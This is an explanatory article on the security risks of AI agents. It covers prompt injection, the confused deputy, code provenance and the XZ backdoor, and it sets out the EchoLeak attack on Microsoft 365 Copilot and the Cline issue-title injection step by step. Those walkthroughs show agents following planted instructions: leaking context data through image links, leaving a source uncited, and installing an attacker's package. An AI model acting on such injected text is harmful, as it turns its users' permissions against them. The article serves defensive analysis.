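# Security risks of AI agents that act for their users, and why the origin of agent-written code is hard to audit

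## How people reason about software, and what changes when an agent acts

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. A chatbot can draft an email, and an agent can also send it from the user's account. Agents now sort mail, search the web and write software. Coding agents read and edit a code repository (the store of a project's files and their history), run commands and submit changes. OWASP, a software security non-profit, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that many developers let them do this with the developer's full permissions and little oversight.

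Agents that act for their users create two security problems. They read text written by strangers, and that text can change what they do with their users' permissions. They also write a growing share of software, but the records of who wrote and checked each change are designed for human authors. People who worry about either problem often say that human-written software is easier to reason about. This is partly true, and how far it is true depends on what information a reader of ordinary software has.

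### What a reader of ordinary software has to go on

A program in an ordinary programming language is a list of fixed instructions, each with one meaning defined by the language. A reader can therefore work out what an instruction will do in every case, including cases that have never come up, and no amount of testing can replace this reasoning.

Programmers also add aids that help people reason about code. Names, comments and documentation describe what the code is for, so a reader can check whether the instructions match that purpose. Types label each value as, for example, a number, text or a date, and a checker rejects a program that mixes them up before anyone runs it. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, but they guarantee nothing about other inputs. A few programs come with a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code meets a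 written specification on every input. Proofs take so much work that they remain rare outside small, critical pieces of software such as operating-system kernels and compilers.

Most users of a program never read its code and rely instead on the people who work on it. The author can explain why the code does something in an odd way. Someone else may have reviewed the code before it was added, and the project's history shows when each line was added and what reason its author gave.

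### One job done two ways

Suppose an office wants every invoice that reaches its shared mailbox to go on to the accounts department. A programmer writes ten lines:

```
ACCOUNTS = "accounts@example.com"
inbox = open_mailbox("office@example.com")
for message in inbox.unread():
    if "invoice" in message.subject.lower():
        for file in message.attachments:
            if file.name.endswith(".pdf"):
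                send_mail(to=ACCOUNTS,
                          subject=message.subject,
                          attachment=file)
    message.mark_as_read()
```

This script can send mail only to the address in `ACCOUNTS`, whatever messages arrive in the mailbox. Only one instruction sends mail, and its `to` field takes the value of `ACCOUNTS`, which the first line sets and no later line changes. If a stranger writes "forward this to me instead" after the word "invoice" in a subject line, the script just copies those words into the subject of its own email.

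The argument assumes that `open_mailbox` and `send_mail` do what their documentation promises, that the mail server has no forwarding rule of its own, and that the file on the machine is the one the reader read. Even if these assumptions hold, the script is not completely safe, because a stranger can still send a forged invoice and the script will pass it on to accounts.

It is also rather bad at its job. It misses the invoice with the subject "Your March statement" and the one that a supplier pasted into the body of an email. An agent copes with both. The office gives it an instruction, to forward every invoice to accounts@example.com, and two tools, one that reads the mailbox and one that sends an email. The work then goes round in a loop:

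1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, puts together one long text. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model continues this text. Its output is either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request for one action, such as sending an email with a given recipient, subject and attachment.
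3. The harness compares the request with whatever limits the developer has set, and carries it out with the user's credentials.
4. The harness adds the result to the text, for instance the contents of an email that the agent asked to read, and the loop starts again.

Reading every line of the harness shows only that the recipient is whatever the model puts in the `to` field. If m₁, …, mₖ are the emails read so far, the script's recipient is the same whatever they contain. The agent's recipient is f(p, m₁, …, mₖ, r), where f is the function the model computes, p is the instructions and tool descriptions, and r is the randomness in how the model picks its words. The model is also a program, made of fixed numbers and arithmetic, but nobody can yet tell from those billions of numbers which emails would make it return a stranger's address. The possible recipients depend on text that the agent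 has not yet read and that, in many cases, nobody has written yet.

Testing helps less than one might hope. If the office tries the agent on 1,000 ordinary emails and sees no mistakes, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate on similar emails is below about 0.3 per cent. But that estimate doesn't apply to an email written to cause a mistake.

A small design change restores most of the old argument. The general email tool can be replaced with one that takes only an attachment and has the accounts address written into its code. The model still decides what counts as an invoice, and may decide wrongly, but the email can again go to only one recipient. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, suggests a similar limit for email agents, allowing them to send mail only to approved recipients.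 It adds that such limits make agents less useful. For example, an office that also wants its agent to answer suppliers can't fix the address in advance.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

One of the emails in the mailbox might contain, in white letters on a white background, a notice that the accounts department has moved and that copies of all invoices should go to a new address. If the agent complies, it has fallen for a prompt injection, which is text from an outside source that an agent treats as an instruction although its user did not give it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types into the system, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants the text in a page or document that the system later retrieves, as with this email.

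Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and in an SQL injection a visitor types a fragment of SQL into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models have no equivalent. A model receives its instructions and the emails it reads as a single sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and it only predicts the next token. Developers can mark which parts are data, train models to prioritise the proper instructions, or run detectors over incoming text. David C argues that each of these methods imposes a distinction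 between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

That is an expert's judgement about present models, not a proof, but the experience of people who train models against such attacks gives it some support. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

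David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has been induced to use its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which the deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form that a machine can run. It ran on a computer shared by many Tymshare customers, who could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. Administrators had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the compiler used that permission to write over it.

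Hardy finds no single line of code at fault. The instruction that wrote the debugging file was correct when its programmer wrote it, and became wrong when the administrators added the permission. The compiler had authority from both its customer and its own licence, and could not specify which it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler holds one for the statistics file, and the customer supplies another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to the billing file cannot supply a capability for it.

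The two file names in Hardy's compiler match the two versions of the invoice job. The name of the statistics file was part of the compiler, as the accounts address is part of the script. The name of the debugging file came from outside, as the agent's recipient may. But the compiler took its outside input in one identifiable place, which a programmer who knew of the danger could find and guard. In an agent, outside text mixes with everything else the model reads, and any of it may affect any tool call. David C therefore places most emphasis on ordinary code that limits what the agent can do. He also repeats a rule of thumb from a public exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's information should drop to that party's privileges. Under a strict reading of this rule, the invoice agent could not even open the next message while a stranger's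 email was in its context.

Human clerks also fall for forged instructions, as in invoice fraud. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, argues in a sponsored SC Media article that developers grow more sceptical as the possible damage grows, whereas the models in coding agents mostly prioritise following instructions. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, and the article contains no measurements. Still, a clerk who gets an odd request can phone the accounts department, and the invoice agent has no tool for that.

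### Where an attacker can reach an agent

The attack surface of a system is the set of all places where an attacker can supply input to it or otherwise reach it. For the script this was the mailbox and the machine it ran on. A typical agent has a good deal more:

- Messages, meaning emails, chats and calendar invitations. For a coding agent they include issues, the bug reports and requests that anybody can file on most public projects. In one of OWASP's examples an attacker hides instructions in an issue and waits for a developer to ask the agent to fix it.
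- Web pages that the agent opens while looking for an answer.
- Files, from shared documents to error logs. Coding agents also load plain-text rules files that steer all their later work, so a single edit to one of these goes on having effects.
- Tool descriptions. The model learns what a tool does from a text that the tool's supplier wrote, and the supplier may change that text after the user has approved the tool.
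- Memory, the notes that an agent keeps between sessions. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quotes David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, who says that the effect of an injection typically ends with the conversation, while a planted memory may come back weeks later. He adds that so far it is mainly researchers who have demonstrated this.
- Plugins, which are packages of code or instructions from third parties. Two common kinds are "skills" and servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools.
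- Credentials, such as passwords, keys and access tokens. They set the value of a successful injection, and an agent that can read them can also leak them.

Some of the danger in plugins has moved from code to text. The vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Among the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22 per cent contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 16 per cent contained code that runs on installation or import. For flagged skills, the figures were 26 per cent and zero. These percentages cover only what one company flagged, so they don't measure how common bad plugins are, but they suggest that a scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss many of them.

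The surfaces matter most in combination. The Frontier Model Forum cites what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The invoice agent with a general email tool has all three. If the tool can send only to the fixed address, the agent loses the third, and a hidden instruction can no longer make it send the office's mail to a stranger.

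### Four questions about where code came from

When an agent writes code, the harm may come much later, on the machines of people who never dealt with the agent. Those people depend on records to learn where the code came from. Most projects keep these records in Git, a program that stores each change as a commit. A commit records the change, an author, a committer (the person who entered it, often the same one), dates and a message. Git also computes an identifier from all of this and from the commits before it, so later tampering can be detected. But the author field is plain text, and whoever makes the commit can write any name in it. The message may end with trailers, which are lines in a fixed format. A co-author trailer names an additional author, and many coding tools add one for themselves.

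On hosting sites such as GitHub, a contributor usually submits commits as a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers can read, discuss, test, and accept or reject.

People speak of the "provenance" of code, the record of where it came from and how it was made, as if it were one thing. The word covers four questions:

1. Who is accountable for the change? OWASP wants a human owner for every piece of AI-generated code, on the ground that the developer who commits it stays responsible for it.
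2. What produced the text? It may have been a person at a keyboard, a particular version of a model, a translation program or a tool that tidies formatting.
3. Which inputs shaped it? For an agent these include the request, the issue, the rules files and every page and tool result that it read on the way.
4. Does the released program match the source that people reviewed? Most users install a finished package and never see the source.

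The answers are independent of one another. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a patch, the agent copies a faulty recipe from a web page, and the engineer commits the result under her own name. The author field correctly shows who is accountable, but it doesn't record the model or the web page. A co-author trailer would identify the model if the tool added one and nobody deleted it. Git has no standard field for the web page. A pull request shows that somebody approved the change, but not how closely they read it. OWASP points out that tests by the agent that wrote the code give no independent assurance.

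To check that a released package matches its source, someone has to rebuild it from the source and compare the two, or rely on a signed attestation of how it was built. Even a perfect match does not guarantee that the package is safe. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) cites Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, which showed that source review cannot reveal every compromise.

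In practice people give most weight to accountability. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a report on a government meeting about software supply chains, says participants thought that users of proprietary software must trust the vendor, while trust in open-source software depends on the code and the process that delivered it. In both cases they wanted to know who was involved. Even that is often hard to find out for agents' tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ox Security could identify a source owner for 70 per cent of MCP servers, compared with 93 per cent of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Sixty-seven per cent of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where outsiders cannot check which code is in use.

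### How far human authorship helps

Human code can still be hard to reason about. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever finishes, and in 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to all non-trivial questions about what programs compute. To adapt the invoice example, we can take any program P that sends no mail and write a new program that runs P and then emails an invoice to a stranger. The stranger receives mail if and only if P finishes. A procedure that could list the recipients of every program's mail would therefore also decide whether P finishes, which Turing proved impossible. This rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't make the ten-line script any harder to read, and programmers mostly try to write code that they and their colleagues can follow.

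Authors don't always succeed. When Hardy last wrote down his system's rule for when a program may open a file, the rule needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Authors also forget, change jobs and lose interest. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) describes how a lot of widely used open-source software depends on one or two unpaid volunteers, and nobody would understand it if they left.

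In XZ Utils, the project they studied, one author was present, helpful and dishonest. Many Linux systems include this set of compression tools, which Lasse Collin had maintained since 2009. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a harmless patch, followed by more patches. In 2022 other accounts, with email addresses that seem to exist nowhere else on the internet, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to add a maintainer. By the end of that year Jia Tan could add commits directly, and in 2023 began to publish releases. Przymus and Durieux found that most of Jia Tan's work went into documentation and translations, which build a reputation and attract little scrutiny.

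In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way in for the attacker. Its main part was inside binary test files, which a compression library needs anyway and which nobody can usefully read. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that the script that activated it was not in the repository but only in the tarballs, the archives from which Linux distributions build their packages. Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, Collin's own page on the incident, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed those tarballs, so the signatures were genuine and correctly identified who had made the files.

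On several Linux distributions, the OpenSSH server, which handles remote logins, loads the xz library indirectly. The backdoor would have let its owner run commands on such a machine without logging in. The code's author, Jia Tan, could be asked about it, but gave a false explanation when the hidden code caused errors in a memory-checking tool. Jia Tan replaced the test files and said that the old ones had come from random data and the new ones used a fixed seed. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because logins on his system took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the affected versions had spread much beyond test editions of Linux. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone exploited it.

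Afterwards, Collin went through almost three years of commits. His Tukaani review notes consist mostly of the word "OK", but the review confirmed eight commits as malicious. The notes also show that when people work together, the name on a change may not identify who wrote it. One commit had looked suspicious because of its time zone. Jia Tan had made it under Collin's name, by agreement, because Collin had written much of it. Collin had also committed some of Jia Tan's work under Jia Tan's name. When GitHub closed the project's pull requests, it wrongly recorded Collin as the person who had closed them.

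The case shows that hostile code can come with a long record of good work, a trusted position and a valid signature, and that what users install can differ from what reviewers see in the repository. Once Freund knew where to look, he and others could extract the hidden instructions, run them repeatedly and work out much of what they did, because the instructions stayed the same each time. The case therefore does not show that human-written code is as hard to examine as an agent's future actions. One case is also not enough to estimate how common such attacks are, and because the discovery depended largely on luck, others may have gone unnoticed.

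This one took its author more than two years of patient work. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to reduce that work by generating many believable contributions. They propose that projects credit automated changes to the tool that made them, as they already do with GitHub's update bot Dependabot, so that nobody earns a maintainer's trust with work a program did.

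## EchoLeak: an email that could make an office assistant disclose its user's data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that comes with Word, Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs. An employee can ask it to summarise the week's emails or find what colleagues have written about a project, and it searches whatever the employee has permission to open. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, an AI security start-up, told Microsoft that a stranger could steal some of this material by sending the employee a single email. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything in it. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws.

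Copilot had fewer powers than the invoice agent, which had a general email tool. Copilot could search and write an answer, but it could not send an email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, an academic study of the case. Data could still reach an outsider through the page that displayed Copilot's answers, a route that someone who looked only at Copilot's own abilities might have missed.

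### How the data could leave

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the account of Aim's own research team. In general terms, the attack runs as follows:

1. The stranger's email reaches the mailbox. Microsoft had put a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections, between incoming text and the model. Aim's email got past it because it read like a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system.
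2. Some time later the employee asks Copilot an unrelated question. Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and chats for relevant passages. The email is long and has sections on many routine office topics, so there is a good chance that one of them matches the question.
3. The model receives one text that contains the question, the internal documents and the stranger's email. Following the email, it picks out the most sensitive item in this text and writes it into a web address that leads to the attacker's server.
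4. The model places this address in its answer as the location of an image. Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside sites, but the filter missed some of the ways in which Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, allows people to write a link.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image, as it does with any picture on a page. A request for a web address delivers the whole address to the server, including the secret.

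The last obstacle was the Copilot page's content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and Teams had a preview service that would fetch any address passed to it. The browser therefore sent its request to Teams, which then sent one to the attacker's server.

In Aim's first working chain, the employee still had to click a link. Another went through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, and worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams route needed neither a click nor an accepted invitation. The email also included a request that nobody refer to it, ostensibly for compliance reasons, so Copilot left it out of the sources under its answer. Reddy and Gujral think the employee would have noticed a broken image at most.

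Accounts differ on whether EchoLeak, usually called a "zero-click" attack, requires any action from the employee. Goldman (2025) writes in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Copilot scans emails in the background, which suggests that the attack could start by itself. In the other two accounts, it starts only when the employee asks Copilot something and the search happens to return the email. The attack could be very damaging, but the attacker could reach only what was in the model's context at that moment, not everything the employee could open. The context included the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had just fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

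The evidence for the technical details is mostly Aim's own account. Reddy and Gujral worked from published material and did not repeat the attack, and Ravia says Aim had to guess at some of the workings of Copilot's search because they are not public. However, Microsoft accepted Aim's report and changed its product because of it.

### Severity, repair and harm

Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave it 7.5 (high). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, shows why the scores differ. Both organizations judged that the attack works over a network, is not complex, and requires no account and no action by the victim. Both also rated the loss of confidentiality as high. But Microsoft judged that an attacker could alter some data and that the damage extended to resources outside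 the faulty component's authority, and NIST disagreed on both points. The second disagreement seems to depend on whether Copilot and the files it reads count as one system or two, which is hard to settle because Copilot is designed to read everything its user can.

The repair took about five months. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that this was very long for such a flaw, partly because the problem was new and it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Microsoft tried a first fix in April 2025 and found more problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full repair to May as well, and report that Copilot now removes embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside material. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. They also could have done little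 to protect themselves, since according to Ravia no administrator's setting would have stopped the attack.

No victim is known. Microsoft told Goldman that Microsoft's customers were unaffected, and exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a third-party copy of Microsoft's advisory, lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. Three days after publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed exploitation as "none" in the public record. Cybersecurity Dive reported Gruss's view that the default configuration had left most organisations at risk until shortly before the article, but he also knew of no evidence that anyone had targeted them.

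These statements agree, but they aren't independent. Microsoft ran the search, the Copilot page and the Teams service, so it had the best records of what had passed through them. It didn't explain in either of its statements how it checked.

### What an access log would show

Most of the components in the chain acted within their permissions, and the attack required no stolen password. The mail server delivered a message to its addressee. The search opened only files that the employee could open. The browser loaded an image from an approved site, and the Teams service fetched an address on request, as designed. The classifier and the link filter did fail, but they were extra checks, and neither controlled access to files.

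Ravia compares the model to a type of Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges, no matter who starts it. Hardy's compiler was in much the same position when it overwrote the billing file. In EchoLeak, the email's sender had no access of their own, but the model had the employee's access and used it to follow the instructions in the email.

If the employee asks about a project and Copilot opens the project's budget to answer, the access log records the employee's account, the file name, the time and that the account had permission. The entry is accurate, but it would be the same if the stranger had never sent the email. An auditor who reads it sees an authorised user reading an authorised file.

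The attack leaves traces elsewhere, including the outside email among the passages that Copilot retrieved and the strange address in its answer. To find them, an investigator needs the full text that went into the model, its full output and a record of outgoing requests. Reddy and Gujral advise organisations to keep such logs, with due regard for privacy. The privacy problem is considerable, because a log like this would collect in one place the secrets that the attacker wanted. The log also would not prove that the email caused the leak. The investigator could test this by running the question several times with the email and several times without it, since the model's output varies, and comparing the answers. This would require the same version of the model.

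*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and published in May 2026, describes the same difficulty. In one of its hypothetical examples, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. Because these actions are carried out under the agent's trusted identity, the audit logs "appear legitimate" and the company notices late.

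### Taking away one condition at a time

Five days after EchoLeak became public, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argued that an attacker can easily steal data through any agent that can access private data, read untrusted content and send data out. Copilot met all three conditions, so if Willison is right, removing any one of them should have stopped the attack.

*Private data.* Without access to mail and files, Copilot would have had little to leak except the conversation itself, but an office assistant needs that access to be useful. Giving the assistant less access, for instance to one project's folder instead of the whole file store, limits the damage but doesn't prevent the attack. Access to private data is easier to remove for agents that browse the web. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers offer a "logged out" mode in which the agent acts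 without the user's credentials.

Copilot could have ignored email from outside the organisation. Reddy and Gujral say that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot were designed never to use messages from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. They suggest sorting sources by level of trust and drawing each answer from only one level, unless the user asks for outside material. An employee could then still ask Copilot to summarise a supplier's email, but not to compare it with the contract in the same answer, even though the employee may want that comparison. Outside text can also reach Copilot in other ways, such as when a colleague pastes it into an internal document, where it looks like internal text.

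*A way to send data out.* Microsoft had tried to remove this condition with the link filter and the list of permitted sites. The list had nearly thirty distinct entries, several covering whole families of addresses, and a single service under one entry was enough to defeat the list. Blocking every route requires knowing what each permitted site will do with a request, including through features that other teams built for other purposes.

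Willison lists fourteen earlier leaks of this general kind, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025, and says that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Given these earlier leaks, Aim's claim that EchoLeak was the first is fairly narrow. Ravia says that in earlier attacks, either the user had to point the assistant at the malicious material or the attacker could extract only very restricted data.

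The Frontier Model Forum describes a newer defence that prevents an agent from automatically fetching any address that is not already in a public index of the web. An address containing a newly stolen secret would not be in the index. Some information can still escape, because an attacker who owns N indexed pages can see which of them the agent fetches. But one fetch reveals at most log₂ N bits. That is 10 bits for 1,024 pages, while a random password of twelve letters and digits contains about 71 bits.

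Reddy and Gujral drew up a table of which defences should stop which step of the attack. They expect that controls on outgoing requests would block the final leak and that labelling outside text as untrusted would not. This supports Willison's rule in this case, though their expectations rest on reasoning and they ran no experiments.

The rule covers only data theft. Even if Copilot had had no way to send data out, it would still have followed the stranger's email, and a different email could have made it give the employee a false answer, such as the wrong bank details for a supplier. The agencies' guidance gives an example in which no data leaves. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to write anywhere on the machines, so it deletes the logs.

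Users can also create the combination themselves. Microsoft supplied all of Copilot's parts and could fix them together, but someone who connects an agent to several MCP servers has no single supplier to do this. Willison thinks such users can stay safe only by never combining the three capabilities. Sometimes a single tool provides all three. GitHub's official MCP server let an agent read strangers' issues, read private repositories and open pull requests that others could see. Coding agents constantly read text written by strangers, and an unauthorised release of the coding agent Cline began with the title of an issue.

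### How often injection works, and whether anyone expects to stop it

The success rate of prompt injection depends on the model, the tools and filters around it, what the tester counts as success, and how many attempts the attacker gets. The Frontier Model Forum says that many problems in agent security still lack standard benchmarks, so two published success rates may come from quite different tests.

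Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, because he would consider that a failing grade in web security. An attacker can send fifty emails at almost no cost, and each additional attempt makes it more likely that at least one gets through. If each attempt independently has a probability q of getting through, the probability that at least one of n does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.05, this is 40 per cent after ten attempts and 92 per cent after fifty.

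Real attempts are correlated, though. If the classifier recognises an email, fifty copies of it will probably all fail, and an email that gets through once will probably get through again. Aim spent about three months studying how Copilot worked, and then needed only one wording that the classifier missed. A low average success rate over a collection of known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker with time to study the system would succeed. The evidence is weaker still if, as Zorz reports, such collections often repeat the same attack.

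In its June 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, which represents several AI developers, calls research on prompt injection "still maturing" and says that security should not rely on detection alone. It says classifiers can reduce attackers' success rates, but that limits on tools and permitted actions give firmer protection when they are enforced outside the model, where no text in the context can override them. For riskier uses, it mentions banning any agent that meets all three of Willison's conditions. It is less confident about asking users to approve each important step, because people who click through such requests may provide only the appearance of oversight. EchoLeak involved no approval step, because displaying an answer did not count as an action.

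This is close to David C's view that the problem may never be completely fixed, although the Forum puts it more hopefully. Gruss, whose company sells protection against these attacks, also blames the design. He told Goldman that the choice is between ad hoc controls and a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, as the experimental system CaMeL tries to do.

The five countries' agencies are stricter for now. They recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. For repetitive work, they suggest also considering other solutions and whether the task needs doing at all. An assistant that searches an employee's entire mailbox seems unlikely to meet these limits, yet Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted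 Copilot by the middle of 2024.

The agencies advise checking an agent's permissions at every request, not only when it starts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated decision. This would help less against EchoLeak than against other attacks. Every check would have passed, because the employee had permission to read each file. To stop the attack, the check would also have had to consider the stranger's email that the model was reading at the time.

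## Cline: from an issue title to an unauthorised software release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers use inside their code editor or from the command line. On 17 February 2026 an unknown person published a version of its command-line program on npm without permission, and for about eight hours anyone who installed the latest version got that one. The attack probably began with the title of a GitHub issue, as most short accounts say, but nobody has shown that it did. Some of the mistakes that made the release possible had nothing to do with AI.

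The issue title matters because Cline had put an agent into its build pipeline, the automated jobs that test, package and publish a project's software. Cline ran these jobs on GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a job in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, read each new issue and wrote a first response. According to Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, more than 12,000 public workflows (sets of such jobs) use Anthropic's ready-made component for running an agent in a pipeline, and more than 1,000 use Google's.

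### How a stranger could reach the publishing credentials

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes a path he found in late December from the issue page to Cline's publishing credentials. Cline's settings let any GitHub user start the agent by opening an issue, and let the agent run commands. The workflow copied the issue's title straight into the agent's prompt. An attacker could therefore use a title that looked like an error message to tell the agent to install a helper package before continuing its work. Installing an npm package can run code supplied by the package's author before the agent has a chance to read it.

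The package could seem to come from Cline. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that when someone copies a project on GitHub and adds a commit to the copy, the commit can also be reached through the original project's address.

At this point the stranger would control one short-lived machine with little of value on it. The job could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not change Cline's code, and the only secret it could directly access was the key for Cline's paid access to Anthropic's model. Cline had restricted the job's permissions more than it had to. GMO Flatt Security warns that Anthropic's component uses an access token with powerful default permissions if a project doesn't specify another. Someone who reviewed this job's permissions on GitHub would have found them fairly modest.

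An intruder could reach other jobs through the cache, where jobs store downloaded dependencies (other people's software that a program needs) for later jobs to reuse. All jobs that run on a project's main branch share one cache, and any of them can write to it, even a job that has no use for it. They cannot overwrite existing entries, but once the cache exceeds 10 GB, GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused longest. An intruder can fill the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the real entries, then store altered ones under the same names. GitHub used to make these deletions once every 24 hours. Since 20 November 2025 it has made them as soon as the cache exceeds the limit, so an intruder can finish the whole operation within a single run of one job.

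Cline published a test version of its software every night at about 2 a.m. UTC, and the job that did this took its dependencies from the cache. If the intruder altered those dependencies, the intruder's code would run inside the job, which held credentials for npm and for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two sites that distribute extensions for code editors. The job for finished releases did not use the cache, and Cline required a maintainer to approve those releases. But anyone who held the nightly credentials could publish finished versions without that approval, because the two extension sites tie a credential to the publisher rather than to one product, and on npm Cline used the same package for nightly and finished versions.

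### Unanswered reports and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January and to the company's chief executive on 18 January, and heard nothing. He sent a last email on 7 February and received a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent's job within 30 minutes, according to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account of the incident. Cline also stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It later told Khan that its slow response had been "unacceptable".

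Cline then started replacing the credentials that might have leaked. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held valid Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, and Khan passed this on to Cline. The next day Cline told him that it had revoked every exposed credential. This was untrue for npm, because someone at Cline had deleted the wrong token during the replacement on 9 February and the exposed one still worked.

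According to Rizwan, Cline had checked npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token did not appear in that view. Trying to use the old token would have revealed the mistake at once, and Cline now requires such a test. The anonymous warning was another chance to catch the error, and Cline conceded to Khan that it should have investigated the warning more carefully.

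On 17 February at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time (11:26 UTC), somebody used the token to publish version 2.3.0.

### What is established and what is inferred

| Step | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start an agent that could run commands | Established | The public settings of the job, which Rizwan confirms |
| An issue title could make the agent run a stranger's code | Tested on a copy | Khan's trials on a mirror of the repository |
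| The stranger could go on from there to the publishing credentials | Accepted by Cline, not tested there | The known behaviour of GitHub's cache |
| Somebody tampered with Cline's cache | Likely | Odd failures of the nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February |
| That person got in through an issue title | Inferred | The easiest known way in |
| Somebody published 2.3.0 with Cline's npm token | Established | Rizwan, and npm's data on the release |

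In Khan's trials the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, executed the planted code every time, though he does not say how many attempts he made. His only change to the copied workflow was to turn on more detailed logging. He tested only this first step. For the cache, he relies on GitHub's description of its service and on earlier cases in which he had used the same method.

The nightly failures are the best evidence that someone had got in. In these runs the last step of the job failed without printing anything, which Khan says almost never happens for innocent reasons. Such failures are also typical of Cacheract, a program he had published to demonstrate attacks on the cache. He could not tell whether the person was another researcher or a criminal, and he calls the triage agent "the most obvious path" into the pipeline but does not confirm that it was used. He says only that the person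 who published 2.3.0 was presumably someone who had exploited the same flaw. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with an issue title and then reports that a third party used the token, without saying how they got it. Neither of them identifies an actual issue whose title was used in this way.

Later accounts leave out these reservations. Snyk writes that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had found. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its title from a grith.ai blog post and quotes a passage that also presents the issue title as the known origin of the token. A full log of the agent's commands might show where the token came from. But Khan had to turn on extra logging to follow the agent in his copy, so Cline's ordinary logs may not contain enough detail. Rizwan doesn't say whether anyone examined them.

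Cline removed the triage job within half an hour of Khan's post, and the nightly job ran once a day. If the token leaked by this route, it probably leaked before 9 February, while Khan's reports were unanswered, and not because he published the details.

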